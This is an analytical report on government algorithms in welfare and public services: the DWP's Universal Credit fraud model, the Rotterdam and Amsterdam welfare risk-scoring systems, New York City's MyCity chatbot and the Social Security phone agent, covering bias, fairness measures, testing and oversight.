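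The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the nationality gap in August 2026. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reported that the watchdog was assured, on the basis of classified evidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain the gap. A model that doesn't use nationality can still refer foreign nationals 2.27 times as often if it uses other facts that differ between the groups, such as how long a person has had a British bank account.

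### The human decision at the end

DWP's "ultimate safeguard" is that a person always decides. This protects honest claimants from being refused by a machine, but officials decide only on the requests they receive, so they cannot correct which claimants are chosen for checks.

Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals, and officials rightly decline two of them. At the ratios in the table, the model refers about 23 of every 1,000 requests from foreign nationals, and officials decline about four. Even if officials never make a mistake, the checks delay eight honest UK claimants in every 1,000 and about 18 honest foreign ones.

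DWP could answer that officials found fraud in about the same share of referrals in both groups, so each referral was equally justified. It also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests can resemble those of honest people in a particular group. Both points are partly persuasive for nationality, though honest members of the group are still harmed. The first does not apply to claimants over 45, because referrals in those age groups were less likely to be correct.

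The department's best argument is that the harm to honest claimants is small. Claimants whom the model referred and an official approved typically got their money one day later than those no fraud control had picked out. But that delay is a median, so up to half of them may have waited longer, and someone asking for an advance may have no money for food. The figure also leaves out honest people whom officials wrongly declined.

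### What the model saved

DWP also defends the model as a way to save money. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025, Peter Schofield, the department's top official, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 declined requests. That is at most about £700 per declined request, or £1.7 million a year. DWP did not answer when PublicTechnology asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

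Advances fraud has probably fallen, but the model accounts for only a small part of the decline. Schofield wrote that DWP's other controls had prevented considerably more fraud than the model. The official estimate of advances fraud went from £20–85 million in 2021-22 to £0–60 million in 2024-25. Because these ranges overlap, fraud may have stayed the same.

DWP also says the model was 2.9 times better than a random sample at finding fraud. It describes the sample as half high-scoring and half low-scoring requests. If DWP had simply averaged the two halves, the ratio could not exceed two, because the high-scoring half would have the model's own hit rate. The department must have weighted the sample in a way it does not explain.

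Even if the factor of 2.9 is correct, most referrals would be wrong, because few advance requests are fraudulent. Fraud and error in advances came to at most £60 million out of £800 million, or 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar, the model's hit rate was at most about 22%, and at least about 78% of the people it referred were honest. DWP could settle the question by publishing the hit rate, but it has published only ratios between groups and has withheld the scale of the model's use from the register.

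### What auditors and Parliament did

Auditors and members of Parliament have asked about the model almost every year since 2022. In 2023 the NAO reported that DWP was spending about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics. DWP had also piloted similar models for claimants' living arrangements, self-employment, savings and housing. The Public Accounts Committee wanted a yearly report to Parliament on how such analytics affected vulnerable claimants. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised the 2023-24 annual report for mentioning a fairness analysis without publishing the results. In July 2024 the information regulator, the ICO, accepted DWP's argument that publishing more about its anti-fraud models could help criminals (*Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

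Early in 2025 the committee concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported. The committee asked to see the latest fairness results, "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. DWP agreed to publish its analysis and released the tables in July 2025. That October the NAO gave a fairly positive account of the department's progress on fraud and put the model's savings at £4.4 million. DWP added the model to the algorithm register in December but withheld 17 fields.

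In February 2026 the committee asked DWP to explain how it would measure the cost-effectiveness of £3.5 billion in new fraud funding, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. In July the National Audit Office qualified DWP's accounts over fraud and error for the 38th year. Its *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that overpayments had fallen from 9.7% to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending. Most of the fall came from a drop in earnings fraud, such as undeclared self-employment income, which is not the kind of fraud the advances model looks for. Also in July, DWP sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published in September.

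In October a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, gave none of these figures. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records her reply that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. This may be literally true, because the model sends requests to an official for review rather than to an investigator.

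This scrutiny led DWP to publish the group disparities and promise to retrain the model, but DWP did not suspend it in the meantime. The NAO and the committee can criticise and recommend, but neither can stop the department from using a tool.

### The tools that went no further

In January 2025 the Guardian reported, from documents released under freedom of information, that DWP had dropped at least six other AI prototypes. They included A-cubed, which was meant to help jobcentre staff steer people into work, and Aigent, which was meant to speed up disability payments. DWP had earlier cited both as successful tests, but officials admitted that making such tools scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested was a major challenge.

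A likely reason the fraud tools continued is that fraud work had money and a simple measure of success. Nothing in this record suggests that they continued because DWP had tested them better. The government set aside £6.7 billion for DWP's work on fraud and error between 2020-21 and 2028-29, according to the NAO's 2025 report *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*. Every declined request counts as a saving, while the financial value of better advice at a jobcentre is harder to measure. Mistakes by fraud tools are also harder to spot, because a wrong flag looks like a routine check and the claimant has no way of knowing that a model was involved, whereas staff soon notice an assistant that gives bad advice.

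The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) seems to have held back the four fraud models it had piloted by 2023, since the National Audit Office (NAO) still counted only one deployed model and four in development and testing in October 2025. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports disparities in the fairness analyses of several pilot tools. If those results are what kept the tools in testing, the department has a working check on deployment that it could describe publicly. The NAO's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, found that DWP has test-and-learn methods for refining pilots before it scales them but could apply good practice more consistently.

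DWP is testing a model that would select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a large programme in which staff check whether claims are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that staff will make all the decisions. This time DWP has a baseline, because reviewers found 20% of claims incorrect in 2024-25, compared with the 24% it had expected. Before expanding the model's use, DWP could select some claims with the model and others with the existing method, without telling reviewers which method selected each claim, and compare the hit rates for each age group and nationality. The fall in the housing benefit hit rate is a good reason to repeat that comparison every year.

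## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both built models to choose which welfare cases to investigate, but only Amsterdam tried its model on live cases before deciding whether to keep it. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 without establishing that it worked better than the city's older methods. Amsterdam ran its model on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, then dropped it because it led to more investigations instead of fewer and the city could not rule out that it discriminated.

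### How Rotterdam's model ranked people

Every year, Rotterdam re-examines some of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to check that they are getting the right amount. From 2017, the city chose many of them with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its source code. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the model worked.

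The model used 315 inputs for each person, such as age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' impressions, including comments on physical appearance. It had 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it, and together they produced a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials investigated the recipients with the highest scores, about 1,000 people in an average year. Some only had to send in bank statements. Others had investigators visit their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

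The model learned from past investigations. Staff had picked some of those cases at random, but others came from anonymous tips or from campaigns targeting one group, such as young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. About half of the people in these records had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random sample. The records included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores nearly three times as much as any other input, and younger people scored higher.

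### What Rotterdam tested

Rotterdam tested the model before routine use, but narrowly. According to *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024), an article in a Dutch law journal, the city's only stated reason for choosing this type of algorithm from a handful of candidates was that it was the most effective in the test phase. The city also assessed the privacy risks of the pilot phase in 2017. The project team's account, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), was still a draft in August 2018, the year after the city began using the model.

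Comparing algorithms shows which of them best reproduces past findings, but not whether any of them improves on the existing way of choosing cases. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that the city had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they performed better than older methods. For the fraud model, the auditors could not trace how staff had settled the ethical questions, and recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The auditors also warned that low literacy, one of the inputs, could stand in for another characteristic and bias the results. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

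Until 2021, Rotterdam chose people to investigate in three ways: at random, through studies of a particular theme, and with the model. The random group gave the city a baseline for evaluating the model, which the British housing benefit pilot lacked. According to internal documents, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, 1,000 investigations chosen by the model would have found about 315 people breaking a rule, against 210 with random selection, and the other 685 would have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain was still small for such an intrusive process.

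The pilot label also seems to have stayed in use after it stopped being accurate. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, their advice on the Rotterdam case for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) find it worrying that such systems run for years as a "pilot" while coming to play an important part in a city's work. They want internal supervisors, such as data protection officers, to examine pilots before the pilots start.

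### What the journalists found

To test whether gender affected the scores, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training records. They set everyone to male in one copy and female in the other, left the rest unchanged, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the model's high-risk threshold. By the same method, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to score above it as single Dutch men.

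These results show that the model directed investigations at certain groups, but not that it was wrong about them more often. The journalists could not check this because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations on privacy grounds. Rotterdam could have checked the error rates for each group in its random sample. Its code included a script to test whether the model selected people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city did look for bias in other ways. It changed the model's variables four times, found bias that it could not remove, and suspended the model in mid-2021.

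van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found such biases before launch by scrutinising the model's categories. That is convincing for the crudest inputs. The panel that advised Algorithm Audit went through the variables one by one. It accepted age and missed appointments, but rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, and caseworkers' views of a person's assertiveness or professional appearance. Rotterdam could have held the same discussion in 2017 without testing anything. It adopted rules on governing algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed a revised version that October.

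### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's welfare officials wanted to show that a city could do better, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

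Smart Check screened new applications, not people already on welfare. Under the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

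The final model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a model that adds up a separate score for each characteristic, so staff can see what each one contributed. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application scoring above 0.56 as worth investigating. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

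The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, called on the city in March 2022 to stop. According to the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the council regarded the use of applicants' year of birth as discriminatory. It also objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The 3% figure is plausible, because caseworkers flagged about 7% of cases and fewer than half of the investigations found anything. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on, since the council could only advise.

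### Choosing a definition of fairness

Amsterdam wanted the model to make mistakes equally often for different groups, but there are several ways to count mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four of these methods for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
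|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of the group that the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the false positive share, which spreads needless investigations evenly across groups, and argued that the false discovery rate is mainly about efficiency.

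Equalising one measure generally leaves others unequal. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, but only 40% of non-Dutch applicants. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by that percentage. Suppose the city cut the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch ones. The model would then wrongly flag 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7 out of every 40.3), against 26% of Dutch ones. Equalising these rates would mean cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to 10.4%, which would leave Dutch applicants with the higher share, the city's own measure. Both measures can be equal only if the two groups have the same proportion of applicants with nothing to investigate or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

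All four measures, like the agreement rate for Canada's visa tool, treat officials' judgements as correct. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation.

### Correcting the bias before the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

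The developers corrected the nationality bias by reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. Among applications with nothing wrong, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and faulty applications.

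| | By nationality, who was wrongly flagged more often? | By sex, who was wrongly flagged more often? |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch people | Women |
| First model, test on past applications | Non-Dutch people, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men, by about as much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch people | Women, by 22% |

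Reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the model for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, for example. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. On the public register, the city listed equal treatment and better selection as advantages of the new approach.

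### The live pilot

The pilot took place between April and August 2023, although sources disagree about the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. City councillors learned of the plan only in March.

Accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center account describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, because it describes enforcement staff checking the flagged applications while other staff handled the rest and could still refer one for investigation. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' earlier results. A stronger design would have had caseworkers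 screen the same applications without seeing the scores, and investigators look into every application that the caseworker or the model flagged.

The model led to more investigations, which were about as likely as before to find a problem. Suppose caseworkers sent 110 applications for investigation and 50 were faulty. If the model sent 165 at the same hit rate, investigators would find 75 faulty applications, but they would also investigate 90 people without finding a problem, up from 60. Amsterdam had built the model to reduce needless investigations, though a city interested only in catching errors might have accepted this result.

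The city's own summary is more favourable, concluding that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with more investigations at the same hit rate. The journalists' account probably deserves more weight because it rests on pilot figures that the city calculated for them, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

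The threshold of 0.56 may have been part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applications, so the threshold was probably too low for live use. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix. The city could have tested a higher threshold without running another pilot, because staff had already checked every application above 0.56. It could have raised the threshold until the model flagged as many applications as caseworkers used to, then compared the hit rates to see whether the model chose better.

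### Why the bias came back in the other direction

Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain than the extra flags. One likely cause is that the developers corrected the model using data only on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, then piloted it on everyone who applied. Reweighting had made the model less likely to flag people with characteristics common among non-Western applicants and more likely to flag people with characteristics common among Western ones. A correction that suited the training data could easily have been too strong for ordinary applicants, most of whom had done nothing wrong. That would explain why the nationality bias reversed, but not why the sex bias did, since the developers had not tried to correct the sex bias.

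Chance may also explain part of the gap between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% gap could be random unless the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants, or more than 300 people. If it wrongly flagged one applicant in 20, the city would have needed about 7,400 applications to distinguish a 22% gap from chance. Collecting that many would have taken more than a year at the pilot's pace. The pilot was therefore too small to show that the model treated men and women equally, which supports the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive.

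### Who stopped it, and why

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." A condition of the project was that it would not cause unintended discrimination, and the city could not be certain that it met this condition. The council agreed to the decision on 17 April 2024, after a committee had discussed the final evaluation and held a technical session. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

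Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. His request was reasonable because the threshold was fixable and the bias results were uncertain, but even that might not have been enough time to settle whether the model was biased. No pilot could show with certainty that a model does not discriminate, so the city's condition was nearly impossible to meet. But the model had also failed to reduce needless investigations, which was reason enough to stop.

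### The bias in the caseworkers' decisions

After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why cities hold AI to a higher standard than people, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, as the council had always said, but she saw this as a reason to fix the welfare system rather than add a model to it.

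This criticism is fair, but it does not justify keeping Smart Check, which in the pilot wrongly flagged the same groups more often than the caseworkers had. The criticism does show that the city applied its condition on discrimination only to the model. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. It did order an outside inquiry into racism and discrimination in its welfare directorates, reported in *Rapportage verkenning anonieme brief* (Çelik, Berndsen and Baggen, 2024). A draft letter from the city administration (Gemeente Amsterdam) also describes training and discussion sessions for staff and managers. Neither the inquiry nor the training can replace a regular count of whom caseworkers wrongly send for investigation. The city knows how to do this because it did such a count while building Smart Check.

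## Chatbots that answer the public

A government chatbot gives its answers directly to the public, and people may act on them the same day. In the Dutch welfare cases, by contrast, an official saw the model's output before anyone lost a benefit. New York City kept its chatbot online for more than two years under a "beta" label, although reporters had found that its answers encouraged businesses to break the law. The US Social Security Administration has an automated agent on its national phone line and publicises how many calls it handles, but not how many questions it answers correctly. Britain held its chatbot back from general release after early trials showed it was not accurate enough.

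### What New York built and tested

New York's chatbot went live in September 2023 as part of MyCity, an online portal for city services. Mayor Eric Adams announced it that October. According to the transcript in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), the city told business owners that they could ask the chatbot questions instead of searching page after page, and that it would help them comply with the rules.

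A user typed a question, and a language model wrote a reply based on more than 2,000 city web pages about business. The city's technology office built the chatbot with contractors on Microsoft's cloud service, at first using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model. Basing replies on official pages makes invented answers less likely, but the software can still miss the page on a particular law, or the model can write something the page does not support. The designers intended replies to include links so that users could check them, but many had none.

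Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the city council in September 2024 that staff had done a "substantial amount" of in-house testing before launch, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), a transcript of the hearing. The city also asked members of the public how they felt about the chatbot's "look and feel". Their reactions could not show whether the answers were right, because people who ask about the law usually don't already know it. When city auditors later wanted evidence of the in-house tests, the technology office gave them a one-page summary that did not show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

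The city's policy on public-facing applications requires performance tests before release, with limits on response times and sign-off by named managers. But the auditors had to turn to federal guidance on managing AI risks for a standard on the reliability of answers.

### What reporters found

The Markup, an investigative news site, tested New York City's chatbot five months after the city announced it. Its March 2024 article, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, reported wrong answers on housing, wages and consumer rights. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, then ran her own test and found more. Within days, other news organisations were trying the chatbot too, including the Associated Press (Offenhartz 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*) and Reuters (Allen, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). *New York's AI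 Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, in the magazine Entrepreneur, added a question about a law that was only weeks old.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord's family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
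| Is there a limit on rent? | No | Yes, for the many rent-stabilised homes |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a law passed in 2020 |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |
| May an employer fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment? | Yes | No |
| Must a shop display the price including any card surcharge? | No | Yes, since February 2024 |

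Except for the one on the minimum wage, every answer in the table told a business that it could do something illegal. One possible reason is that a ban may appear on only a few of the 2,000 pages, and when the software misses them, the model answers as if there were no rule. These answers put tenants, workers and customers most at risk, and they could not correct the answers because they never saw the conversations.

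The chatbot's answers to the same question also varied. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords must accept vouchers, but ten colleagues then asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. A tester who asked only once could have received the correct answer and marked the question as passed.

These tests do not give an error rate, because the reporters chose questions where a mistake would matter. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the technology office, said the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, and that may well be true. Still, the reporters asked questions that a landlord or restaurant owner would ordinarily have. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade association for restaurants, had heard about errors from a business owner before The Markup contacted him.

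### The decision to keep it online

Adams acknowledged on 2 April 2024 that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" and kept it running. He called it a pilot and argued that any technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". Real users do ask things that testers never think of, but the city could have found the errors on tips, cash and the minimum wage by having its own lawyers ask a few dozen questions. Adams could also have limited the chatbot to questions about opening hours and permit forms while staff fixed the rest.

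At a panel in March, New York City's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, mentioned an airline whose chatbot had misled a customer and told the audience, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A contractor who worked on the city's chatbot recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

The city changed the warnings instead of closing the tool. The page had said that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text called it a beta product, told users to check its answers against the links, and warned them not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The chatbot said yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. Such warnings shift the work of checking answers to users. Rigie objected that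 the chatbot defeats its purpose if owners have to ask their lawyers whether an answer is right.

When Entrepreneur repeated The Markup's questions that week, the chatbot now answered several correctly but was still wrong about cash and the minimum wage. One would expect this if staff were correcting the answers that reporters had complained about, although neither the city nor Microsoft explained the errors.

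In the summer of 2024 the city moved the chatbot to the newer GPT-4 model and added controls for questions outside its scope. At the September hearing a council member, Jennifer Gutiérrez, told Fraser that people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before. He answered that staff had reviewed every conversation in which users had asked one of the questions in the news reports, and that errors beyond the reported cases were rare, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). Reviewing real conversations was a good idea, but he gave no numbers. Fraser was already planning to widen the chatbot's scope. In March 2025 the city added material from 311, its general information line, so the chatbot covered city services for all residents.

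### Why a public beta is operational use

Software companies release beta versions so that volunteers can find faults before the main launch. MyCity's beta had no user limit or end date, and by late 2025 officials had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's algorithm register, lists the chatbot as "fully autonomous" and in continuous use. The register's guidance counts giving information to the public as a material impact on people's interests. By the definitions in the first section, the chatbot was in operational use from the day it opened.

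The same register shows that the technology office knew how to run a pilot. From June to August 2025 it tested Microsoft's Copilot with selected staff, using 50 trial licences, to find out whether the product was useful and how to manage it. By contrast, the tool that business owners used to ask about employment law was open indefinitely.

The beta label mattered because officials used it to excuse errors. A business owner who withholds workers' tips on the chatbot's advice has broken the law whether or not the tool was in beta. Jevin West, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that the stakes are higher for public bodies because people trust information from government more. Nobody knows how many people acted on a wrong answer. The city deleted most conversation data within 30 days, which protected users' privacy but made it harder to find out.

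### What the auditors found

The city's technology office eventually reported that the chatbot's accuracy was over 95% every week, with almost no made-up answers. It gave this figure in its response to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December. The auditors objected that the office had counted only prompts for which it had recorded a question and response, leaving out other questions people asked. When all the questions were counted, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. Both figures rely on the city's own marking of the answers.

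The user feedback figures had a similar problem. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The city reported about 2.25% negative feedback, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200 and treats everyone who did not leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors reported 71%, which is 50 divided by 70. That is probably too high, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure is a substitute for having someone who knows the law check a random sample of answers.

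By then the chatbot's main fault seems to have changed from giving illegal advice to not answering. The city had analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about putting out a restaurant's trash, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed reply when they asked again. Rewording a question about summer camps, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the result, which is hard on people who are still learning English. The city had apparently restricted what the chatbot would answer, which would reduce illegal advice but leave more people without a useful answer.

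The auditors recommended structured tests for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The technology office disagreed with this and their six other recommendations, and said it already did such testing.

### The end of the beta

Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor in January 2026 and that month named the chatbot as a possible saving, calling it "functionally unusable". According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the news reports and suggested the saving to him. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that said its "beta test has ended" but gave no results from the test.

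Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars, and earlier reports said that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000. The cost of running it is unclear. If the half million was a yearly figure and people kept asking about 1,100 questions a month, each answer cost about $38. Mamdani admitted that the saving was trivial beside the $12 billion budget gap he was trying to close. He does not oppose AI in general, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that his administration was beginning to adopt it.

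### The Social Security phone agent

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people, many of whom get help through its national 800 number. In August 2024 it moved that line to a new phone platform, and in April 2025 it added an automated agent that greets callers and asks how it can help, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, the American organisation for older people. The platform reached the national line before the field offices. By July 2025 it was running in 841 field offices, or 70% of them, according to the SSA's *SSA Accomplishments* (2025). Starting with a few offices would have limited the damage from any mistakes.

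Former officials say that the agency tested such a bot under President Biden but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the chief information officer, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that her team first wanted to clean up the policy data behind it, which would take longer. "We wanted to ensure the automation produced consistent and accurate answers," she said. The agency did not respond to KFF Health News, and former officials have reasons to defend their record. But if their account is right, a quality check was holding back the bot's release until new leaders removed it.

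Unlike MyCity's chatbot, the phone agent is unlikely to invent a law, because it gives prepared replies to 74 common questions. But a reply can be correct and still have nothing to do with the caller's problem. In about 25 test calls by AARP, the agent sometimes could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with very low incomes. One client of a Philadelphia legal aid group asked about an overpayment appeal and was told about a federal railroad pension. Kristen Dama, a lawyer with the group, also said the agent had improved dramatically since launch. Callers can try to get past it by saying "agent".

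### What Social Security measured

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit of the Social Security Administration's phone figures, and the agency's inspector general published *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* in December 2025. The auditors recalculated the published numbers for the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, and found them accurate. They also explained that the headline figure, the "average speed of answer", counts a caller who accepts a callback straight away as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

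| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average hold time for callers who stayed on the line | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 3.4 million | 911,000 |

Every measure improved, but the headline makes the service look much faster than it was for most callers. The agency calculated its figures correctly but chose a measure that hid most of the waiting. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presented the audit as confirmation of the agency's figures. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that Warren accused the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, of lying about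 waits that were more than three times as long as he claimed.

It is also uncertain how much of the drop in waiting times was due to the bot. In July, three months after the bot arrived, the agency moved about 1,000 field office employees onto the phone line, and the average speed of answer fell to 7.5 minutes from 13.3 in June. Call volumes had also fallen since their peak in March.

The agency's other main claim is that it served 68 million callers in 2025, 65% more than the year before. Automation handled 35 million of them and employees 33 million. The claimed increase implies a total of about 41 million in 2024, when automation handled about 3.6 million and employees 37 or 38 million. On these figures, employees helped fewer people than before, and the whole increase came from automated calls. The comparison is rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data and the agency overcounted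 automated calls until April 2025.

It is unknown whether those 35 million people got what they needed. In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents said a single contact had resolved their issue, but the agency offers the survey only to callers who speak to an employee. Dama described clients whom the bot cut off once it treated their question as answered, and those callers would apparently count as served. The agency reviews transcripts to find problems, so it has the material for a proper test. Staff could take a random sample of automated calls each month, judge whether each caller got a correct and relevant answer, and call some of them back to ask.

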